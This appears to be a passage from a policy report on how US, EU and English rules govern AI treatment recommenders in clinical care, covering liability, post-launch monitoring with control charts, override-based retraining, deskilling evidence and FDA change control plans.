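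A model can also fail the fourth criterion when the decision isn't urgent. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, describe the development and validation data in enough detail, or show which variables drove the advice.

The regulatory status of a language-model tool like AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes and comments on the treatment plan, is much harder to predict. The FDA tolerates software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, provided a professional revises and finalises it and the other conditions hold. But it regards a tool that ranks depression treatments as a device if the tool doesn't supply the full studies it relies on or identify which of them best match the patient.

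Most language models would struggle with that second example, because their answers come from training on a huge body of text, not from a list of studies. A system that retrieves a guideline and quotes the relevant passage is closer to what the FDA wants. Even then, a citation shows only that the advice matches a source, and the model may have produced it for other reasons. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address AI as such or chatbots for clinicians. If the same model advises patients directly, its advice function is a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk uses.

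### The evidence a US device must supply

A developer whose software is a device usually takes one of three routes to market.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show | Evidence from patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the old one | Often only tests on past records, if any |
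| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind and carries low to moderate risk | Its benefits outweigh its risks, given controls that the FDA sets | Usually some clinical data |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Usually a clinical trial |

The FDA can require different types of review for products with similar purposes. For example, ordinary blood glucose test systems need 510(k) clearance, while implanted continuous glucose monitors need premarket approval (Fitzgerald, 2026, *FDA Updates Broaden Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Devices Under Enforcement*).

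Under the 510(k) route, the FDA judges whether a device is about as safe and effective as its predecessor, so a weakness in the first product's evidence can carry over to later ones. The De Novo route matters more for recommenders because few have a predecessor. The FDA authorised DreaMed's Advisor Pro, the insulin software in the six-month trial by Nimri and colleagues, through De Novo in 2018, two years before the trial's results came out. The FDA can therefore authorise a treatment recommender without waiting for a long randomised trial. None of the three routes always requires evidence that patients live longer or have fewer complications.

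The AI Clinician has no obvious predecessor, so its developers would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval, depending on how the FDA judged the risk of a wrong dose. If a US trial posed a significant risk to patients, they would also need the agency's permission to run it. Before any of this, a developer can ask the FDA for a formal opinion on how it would classify the product, or for feedback on a validation plan.

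### The guidance the FDA withdrew

On 7 January 2026, a day after publishing the new decision-support guidance, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Under the 2017 guidance, developers would show that the software's output had a sound link to the medical condition, that the software processed its inputs correctly, and that the output achieved its purpose in the intended patients. They would provide more evidence for riskier software.

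The third step is the hardest for a treatment recommender, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other treatment. The 2017 guidance gave developers and reviewers a shared starting point, though it didn't settle how much a developer could prove from past records. Without it, no FDA document specific to software clearly explains when an estimate from past records is enough, when the agency expects a silent trial, or when it would accept only a randomised trial.

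Fitzgerald finds the withdrawal perplexing but doesn't think it leaves a large gap, because the FDA's general guidance on designing clinical studies still applies. That guidance does help with designing a trial, but it helps less with deciding whether one is necessary. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, suggests that the withdrawal either fits the recent loosening of digital health rules or corrects an ill-advised case of regulatory copying and pasting.

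The reissued decision-support guidance adds to the confusion because, three weeks after the withdrawal, it still listed the clinical-evaluation document among the FDA's "existing policies". It linked to the copy kept by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which wrote the document. A developer can still use the three steps as a sensible structure, but should get the FDA's written agreement on the evidence.

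### Treatment software in the European Union

In the EU, software with a medical purpose for individual patients is generally a medical device if it does more than store, transmit or look up information, even if a clinician can check its advice. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation then sets its risk class according to the harm a wrong decision could cause.

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class | Likely example |
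|---|---|---|
| Less serious harm | IIa | Choosing between diabetes drugs in a stable patient |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb | Adjusting insulin doses |
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III | The AI Clinician |

The examples are estimates, and a manufacturer could argue for a lower class. All three classes need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority to check devices. Every manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies and data from equivalent products. Class III devices normally require a clinical investigation on patients as well. A hospital that builds a recommender for its own use can avoid much of this process if no suitable product is on the market, but it must still meet the basic safety requirements.

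The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most AI devices in class IIa or above. The developer must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify which error rate to report. A developer could report high agreement with doctors and nothing about harm, so a hospital should still ask for the unsafe rate and its denominator.

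The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, decide not to use the system, override it and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This is the most explicit treatment of automation bias in any of the three legal systems, but it requires only awareness of the bias, not results. Training in AI didn't protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from planted errors. A hospital could comply by giving staff a course and an override button without learning how many unsafe doses they stop.

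Under the Act's original text, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would revise the device rules, including software classification, and many of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The existing rules, including the 2027 date, hold unless an amendment is in force, so developers should check the current consolidated texts before planning around either proposal.

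### Safety standards in the NHS

England has two clinical-safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital trust. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case.

The second standard, the more unusual of the two, requires a hospital to examine the hazards created by its own wards, staffing and records, not simply file the manufacturer's documents. For the AI Clinician, the manufacturer could report how often the model recommends an excessive dose, but only the hospital could say whether a senior doctor is available at night when a junior wants a second opinion.

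Under both standards, each hazard is rated by its severity and likelihood, and residual risk should be calculated at this step. If a safety officer rates an unsafe dose as "unlikely" because a doctor reviews every recommendation, the hazard log should give the catch rate behind that judgement. The standards don't require a measured catch rate or a randomised trial, and they don't set a maximum error rate, so their value depends on the evidence that the safety officer insists on.

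The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces device law separately. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on old EU directives. These regulations allow manufacturers to put much decision-support software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The MHRA plans to move higher-risk software into classes that need outside assessment. It has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers, the NHS and regulators work through problems with real products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. Until new regulations take effect, a recommender that would be class III in the EU could face a much lighter assessment in Britain.

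### How the systems compare

| | US, exempt software | US, regulated device | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must validate? | The developer, with no FDA review before sale | The developer, with FDA review on the routes above | The developer, with a notified body's review for class IIa and above | The manufacturer and the deploying hospital, in addition to device law |
| What must they say about errors? | The FDA recommends giving validation results and limitations | Performance and warnings, as the FDA requires for that device | Performance and remaining risks, plus accuracy figures under the AI Act | Hazards and remaining risks, in a safety case with no set error limit |
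| What counts as human review? | A professional who has the time and information to check the basis of the advice | Whatever the authorised use specifies | Trained people who can interpret, override and stop the system | Whatever controls the safety case relies on |
| Must they show better patient outcomes? | No | Not always; a clinical trial is usual only for premarket approval | Not necessarily, though class III normally needs a clinical investigation | Not under the NHS standards |

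These regulatory systems all rely on clinicians to stop unsafe advice, and in the US that reliance is the legal basis for the exemption. None of them has a general rule that developers measure how often clinicians do so.

### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that some of its ideas for controls after launch may need new legal powers. More than 500 comments had come in by the time the October deadline passed, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

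The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first scale as running from general information, through advice that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. Covington's law-firm summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), notes that these scales don't determine whether software is a device, which is the first question many developers face.

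The FDA is also considering a "competency-based approach" similar to the way doctors are assessed (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026), partly because it thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual method of testing a representative sample (FDA, quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Taken literally, this understates what sampling can do. If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, the statistical limit on its error rate holds however many other cases are possible, provided the 300 are a fair sample of real use. In practice, nobody has a fair sample before launch, the same question can produce different answers, and an expert has to judge each answer. A competency test doesn't solve these problems. A doctor who passes an exam has also had years of supervised practice, and in the Kenyan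 trial, better treatment plans didn't clearly lead to better outcomes.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raises a related objection on behalf of business. Its members include device makers, developers of the underlying AI models and some health systems. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as choosing suitable treatments or recognising when to refer a patient, instead of claims of general competence. It also asks the FDA to give examples of when a silent trial would provide reliable enough evidence. Both requests are sensible and would make it easier for a hospital to work out what a developer has shown.

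The Chamber is less convincing on human review. It argues that when the FDA assesses consequences, it should consider any reviewer between the output and the patient, including that person's qualifications. This is right in principle, because a doctor can stop a harmful dose before the patient receives it. But it would let a developer claim lower risk based on a safeguard that someone else has to operate. The FDA could reasonably accept the claim if the developer had measured how often such reviewers catch the product's real errors.

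### Who answers when a patient is harmed

If a patient in the US dies after a doctor accepts an unsafe dose recommended by software, the family can sue the doctor for negligence. They usually have to show that a competent doctor would have acted differently. They may also sue the hospital for its staff's mistakes or for introducing the software carelessly, or try to show that the software was defective or lacked a proper warning.

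A doctor can be blamed for either accepting or rejecting the software's advice. If the doctor accepts bad advice, a lawyer can argue that anyone who examined the patient would have seen the error. If the doctor rejects good advice and the patient dies, the log will contain the software's different recommendation. Doctors in the Imperial College simulation often rejected safe advice. At the same rate over 14 recommendations per stay, and assuming the rejections fell at random, nearly every patient's record would contain at least one rejected safe dose. Many of these patients die of sepsis regardless of treatment, and their records would then look bad for the doctor.

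For now, doctors are probably legally safer following usual practice, because a court will compare their decisions with it. This gives them a reason to accept advice that matches their own judgment and ignore advice that doesn't, which removes most of the benefit of a recommender. If a tool becomes part of usual practice, rejecting its advice becomes the risky choice.

The "liability sink" argument is that clinicians end up being held liable for developers' faults. The US exemption makes this more likely because developers face less regulation if a clinician can independently review the advice, and after an injury they can cite that same review to blame the clinician. Premarket approval can have a similar effect because it gives the manufacturer legal protection that the doctor using the device does not have. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this federal approval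 blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer.

Causation is hard for any party to prove. A court usually asks whether the patient would, more likely than not, have avoided the injury with different treatment. In the earlier example of a trial that raised survival from 70% to 75%, the results are consistent with any probability from 0% to 100% that the new treatment caused a particular death. Experts would have to argue from the course of the patient's illness, and the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

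The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, wants responsibility for harm from clinical AI divided among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that an AMA issue brief from November 2026 gives each group separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. It had earlier asked the federal government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors, in its position on the 2025 AI action plan.

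*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups in the FDA's consultation asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for faults in the model, since a ward doctor can't inspect the training data and a small hospital can't run a test on thousands of patients. It is weaker for faults that arise locally, such as a delayed laboratory feed, a missing night consultant or an override that takes six clicks, because the developer may never see them.

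On the developers' side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for requirements proportionate to risk, with credit for safeguards such as human oversight. In an earlier letter, the technology trade group CTA acknowledges that few protocols establish who should monitor generative AI tools once a hospital has them, but it opposes burdensome mandates and prefers partnerships between the FDA, developers and hospitals. These proposals concern regulation and leave doctors' risk of being sued largely unchanged.

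Developers also have reason to disagree among themselves about where responsibility should lie. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's language model can't inspect that model any better than a doctor can. The FDA has suggested letting model developers file confidential information with the agency for reference in its reviews. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the company selling the medical device would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. But that company is in a stronger position than the doctor, because it chose the model and can test it before selling the product.

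The FDA can't settle most of this, since malpractice is mainly a matter of state law. But the division of liability affects safety as well as compensation. If the developer took on half of the doctor's liability for a missed error, the odds that advice was unsafe would have to be twice as high before the doctor had reason to reject it, so the doctor would stop fewer unsafe doses. Protecting doctors completely would therefore make their review a weaker safeguard, while leaving them with all the liability would give developers too little reason to fix the model. Shared responsibility looks best, with each party answering for what it can control: the developer for the model and its stated error rates, the hospital for the conditions of review, and the doctor for using the time and information available.

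The EU has moved some of the burden to manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption. The Commission has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

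### Renewing prescriptions without a prescriber

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Under the plan, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can issue renewals without a clinician reviewing each one.

If those 250 checks found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. That might be tolerable for renewing a cholesterol drug in a stable patient, since a missed renewal also does harm. It would be too high for medicines where a change in kidney function turns last year's dose into an overdose. After the initial checks, only a pharmacist or the patient can catch a mistake, so the software's error rate accounts for nearly all of the risk.

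The pilot was still disputed in mid-2026. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to it in *The Salt Lake Tribune* after the AMA's annual meeting, arguing that patients need such systems to be safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the uses that the FDA's January guidance doesn't address. Blame is at least simpler to assign here because, with no doctor approving each renewal, the company can't say that a doctor should have caught the error.

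## Monitoring, overrides and updates after deployment

A recommender that was safe at launch can become unsafe if the hospital admits different kinds of patients, changes a laboratory test or adopts a new sepsis protocol, or if the developer updates the model. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the recommender's errors for as long as clinicians use it.

There is little evidence that hospitals do this. In the blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) says a review of 12 clinical AI deployments found none that reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, and it didn't turn up in several searches, so its scope is unconfirmed and the 12 deployments may not include any treatment recommenders. Yesil also treats unreported oversight as absent,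 though a hospital can monitor a tool without publishing how.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* examined two AI deployments in the NHS and found that, when the tools went live, plans for monitoring and stopping them were among the less complete items.

### What to record and when to act

Zhao's monitoring list includes the mix of recommended actions, data quality, overrides, and outcomes overall and by subgroup. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, adds that hospitals should suspend a system when required inputs are missing or performance leaves preset limits. Neither source specifies these limits. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the evidence on specific methods sparse, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*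 leaves the choice of triggers to future research. The thresholds below are therefore only a starting point for a sepsis recommender, and a hospital should set its own before launch.

| Record | Review | Investigate if | Restrict if | Shut down if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: missing, late or implausible values | At every recommendation, with a weekly summary | Missing values are twice as common as in the silent trial | A patient lacks a required input (withhold advice for that patient) | The data feed fails or mixes up patients |
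| Recommendations: doses, broken rules, blocked doses, software version | Weekly | The control chart described below raises an alarm | One drug or patient group accounts for most of the broken rules | The unsafe rate is clearly above the limit stated at launch |
| Overrides: the clinician's plan, final dose, time taken and reason | Monthly | The rate rises or falls by a quarter | Clinicians on one ward or shift often accept bad advice | The catch rate is too low for the safety case |
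| Outcomes: deaths and serious injuries | Each serious event within two days, totals every quarter | The advice could explain a serious injury | Two similar injuries follow the same kind of advice | Reviewers attribute a death to a fault that could recur |
| Subgroups: all of the above by age, sex, kidney disease and complexity | Quarterly | One group's unsafe rate is double the average | The investigation confirms the difference | The team can't confine the fault to one group |

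Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, grade clinical software on five levels: giving information, giving advice, preparing orders for a clinician to confirm, acting within set bounds without case-by-case approval, and managing care adaptively. They propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. Because they grade each task separately, a hospital could stop the software from preparing vasopressor orders but still let it give advice about fluids.

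### How long a doubling takes to detect

A control chart tracks a rate and raises an alarm when the rate moves further than chance would usually take it. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits rare events. Suppose 1% of patients received any unsafe recommendation before launch, and the hospital wants to know if that share doubles. The chart keeps a score S, which starts at zero and changes after each patient:

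S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k)

Here x is 1 if the patient received any unsafe advice and 0 otherwise. If p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the rate to detect, then

k = ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))]

For a normal unsafe-advice rate of 1% and a raised rate of 2%, k, the amount subtracted from the score for each patient, is 0.0144. At the normal rate, each patient adds 0.01 on average, which is less than k, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 2%, the average addition is larger than k and the score tends to climb. If the alarm threshold is 4, a score that starts at zero reaches it if five patients in a run of 69 receive unsafe advice.

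The table compares a small hospital with 10 sepsis patients a month and a large one with 100. The figures are approximate averages, so an unlucky hospital could wait much longer.

| Alarm threshold | Patients between false alarms | Patients before a doubling is detected | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 870 | 225 | 22 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 2,300 | 370 | 3 years | 4 months |
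| 4 | 5,400 | 540 | 4½ years | 5 months |

A threshold of 4 would suit the large hospital, which would get a false alarm about every four and a half years. By the time the chart detected a doubling, about 11 patients would have received unsafe advice instead of the usual five or so. With a threshold of 2, the small hospital would get a false alarm about every seven years but would still need nearly two years to detect a doubling. It would do better to investigate every case of unsafe advice, since only about one would occur every ten months at the normal rate.

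Counting recommendations instead of patients would make the chart react faster, but five wrong recommendations in a row for one patient could then set off the alarm. Small hospitals could also pool their data. Ten together would detect a fault that affected them all as fast as the large hospital would, but if the rate doubled at one hospital, the pooled rate would rise by only a tenth.

### What a falling override rate means

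Published override rates vary widely. A review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, but only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and their rates ranged from 12% to 38%. Judging whether any of these rates is too high requires knowing how much of the advice was good.

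A change in the override rate over time at one hospital is just as ambiguous. In the invented example below, the rate halves in both cases. "Bad advice" here means advice that experts would judge wrong for the patient, whether or not it breaks a written rule.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Overrides | Bad advice | Bad advice stopped | Bad advice reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 200 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
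| Later, if the advice has improved | 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Later, if clinicians check less | 100 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Clinicians may check recommendations less because they have come to depend on the tool or are tired. Fatigue can raise or lower the override rate, since tired doctors tend to dismiss warnings but accept pre-filled doses.

To tell these cases apart, a hospital needs independent experts to review a random sample of accepted and rejected advice. The reviewers should see what the clinician could have known at the time, but not the clinician's decision or the patient's outcome. Software can find every recommendation that broke a written rule, so the reviewers mainly look for bad advice that broke no rule.

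The sample of accepted advice has to be fairly large. In the last row of the table, 12 of the 900 accepted recommendations were bad, and a random sample of 100 would miss all 12 about a quarter of the time. A sample of 300 would almost always include at least one. Reviewers can also check extra cases where the advice differed sharply from the clinician's own plan, as long as they don't count these in the random sample.

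### Training the model on overrides

Singh and colleagues, from the company Altitude, propose using overrides to train the recommender. A clinician who replaces the recommended treatment r with another treatment a′ has expressed a preference between them. Developers already train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and this method treats overrides similarly:

P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[R(a′) − R(r)]))

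R is the model's estimate of a treatment's value for that patient. Training adjusts R to make the choices clinicians made more probable. The weight β rises with the clinician's estimated skill in that area of medicine, so an experienced doctor's override changes the model more than a beginner's. If a′ is better by one point, the formula gives an 88% chance that a clinician with a β of 2 prefers it, but only 62% for one with a β of 0.5.

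The proposal divides overrides into five types, only one of which directly changes the estimated value of a treatment.

| Reason for the override | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the model doesn't | The patient isn't taking a prescribed medicine | Add the missing information to the model's inputs |
| The clinician disagrees | The patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Change the estimated value of the treatment |
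| Practical constraints | No time to counsel the patient at this visit | Leave the case out of training |
| A local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the model's inputs |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Support the clinician and keep the advice |

The method needs the skill estimate because clinicians sometimes reject a recommendation out of inexperience. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a recommended heart-failure drug because they have never started a patient on it. If all 50 count equally, the model learns to stop recommending a good drug. The 15 experienced clinicians outweigh the others only if each of their decisions counts more than about 2.3 times as much.

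The software has to infer both the reason for an override and the clinician's skill. It rates clinicians as more skilled when the current model predicts their choices well, so a doctor who keeps catching a real fault could get a low rating, and the model would learn less from that doctor's overrides. Singh and colleagues recognise that this is circular. Their safeguard is to reject a trained model if the treatments it recommends are associated with worse patient outcomes in separate data, but they acknowledge that confounding could affect this comparison.

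The method can also teach the model mistakes that experienced clinicians share. In the records Festor and colleagues studied, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases. If some of those decisions were wrong and senior doctors rejected advice to treat, the model would learn to stop giving that advice. Clinicians would then have nothing to override, so the error would go uncorrected and the falling override rate would look like progress. Singh and colleagues describe this danger and recommend monitoring what the system has stopped recommending. Their own model also takes account of how insurers pay the clinic, so the treatments it learns to prefer may partly reflect financial incentives.

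Singh and colleagues developed the idea while working on a live system for chronic disease, but they have not yet published results showing that it improves advice or patient outcomes. They argue that it suits chronic disease because the same clinicians make similar decisions repeatedly and later see how patients do. This happens much less on a sepsis ward. For now, having people investigate overrides would be safer than automatically training a model on them.

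### How a recommender changes its own data

After a treatment recommender is deployed, its recommendations influence the treatment choices in hospital records, which doctors previously made by themselves. If doctors accept nearly all of the recommendations, few patients in the records received any other treatment, and those few are unusual because a doctor had some reason to reject the recommendation.

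Suppose a high and a low vasopressor dose are equally good for a group of 1,000 patients, and the software recommends the high dose for all of them. Doctors accept it for 950 patients, of whom 190 (20%) die. They give the low dose to the other 50.

| Why doctors rejected the high dose | Deaths on the low dose | What a retrained model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The patients were already recovering | 2 of 50 (4%) | The low dose is five times safer |
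| The patients had frail circulation in the fingers and gut | 20 of 50 (40%) | The high dose halves mortality |

Both conclusions are wrong, and the second would make the model more confident in its own recommendations. The cause is ordinary confounding, made worse because the recommender has removed most of the variation in treatment. Agreement with doctors also becomes a misleading test, because a new model can score well by repeating the old model's recommendations to them.

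A hospital can limit the damage by recording the clinician's plan before the advice appears, then recording the advice, the dose the patient received and the software version. Developers should keep records from before the launch as a separate test set, although these become dated. With ethical approval, a hospital could also hide the advice for a small random share of patients. These patients' records would show current practice with less influence from the tool, though Zhao warns that doctors may by then have learned to anticipate its advice.

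### Whether clinicians lose skill

The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps, counting only examinations done without it. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) could reflect a loss of skill, but the study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could also explain it.

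A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had such software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
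|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and afterwards. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. Adjusting for which doctor did each examination leaves almost no improvement (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the interval of 0.76 to 1.12 is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

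Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using the software. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after doctors began using the software, though their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

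These studies concern detection rather than treatment. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is a different skill from choosing a vasopressor dose, so doctors who use a dosing tool may lose more skill, less skill or none. But like the Polish doctors, ward staff with a treatment recommender use it every day and must still notice when it is wrong. The share of wrong recommendations that staff catch in tests before deployment may therefore not hold afterwards.

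It would be sensible to measure the catch rate again after about three months, the length of the Polish follow-up, and then every year. The test should include some cases without advice, to check whether doctors can still choose a dose themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 83% to 70%, researchers would need about 160 unsafe recommendations in each round, or 80 doctors who each review two. One hospital will struggle to detect such a modest decline, but hospitals that use the same tool could share the work.

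### Updating a model under a change control plan

In the US, a developer who changes an authorised device may need to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan lets the developer get approval for certain changes in advance. Changes covered by the plan don't need a new application, but some others still do (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024.

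A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For a sepsis dosing model, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the model once a year on newer records from the same hospitals, with the same inputs, dose levels and kinds of patient |
| How the developer will make, test and introduce them | Require no broken rules among 300 new patients exposed to each hazard, and no more sudden dose changes than in the authorised version. Run the update silently for four weeks and keep the old version ready |
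| The effect of the changes | Explain how retraining could harm patients, for example by raising doses in a group with few records, and how the tests would reveal it |

Adding vasopressin, treating children or letting the pump give doses without approval would fall outside this plan and probably need a new application. The developer should also explain in the plan how it will handle records from after the launch, since yearly updates would otherwise train the model on data it has influenced.

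If each update is allowed an unsafe rate up to 10% higher than the previous version's, seven updates could nearly double the rate even though each one passes. Each new version therefore has to meet the same limits as the version the FDA first authorised.

An update can also change which errors the model makes. If retraining mainly removes the obvious errors, the model makes fewer unsafe recommendations, but clinicians catch a smaller share of those that remain. The hospital then needs to test its clinicians again with the new version's errors, even if the FDA doesn't need to review the update.
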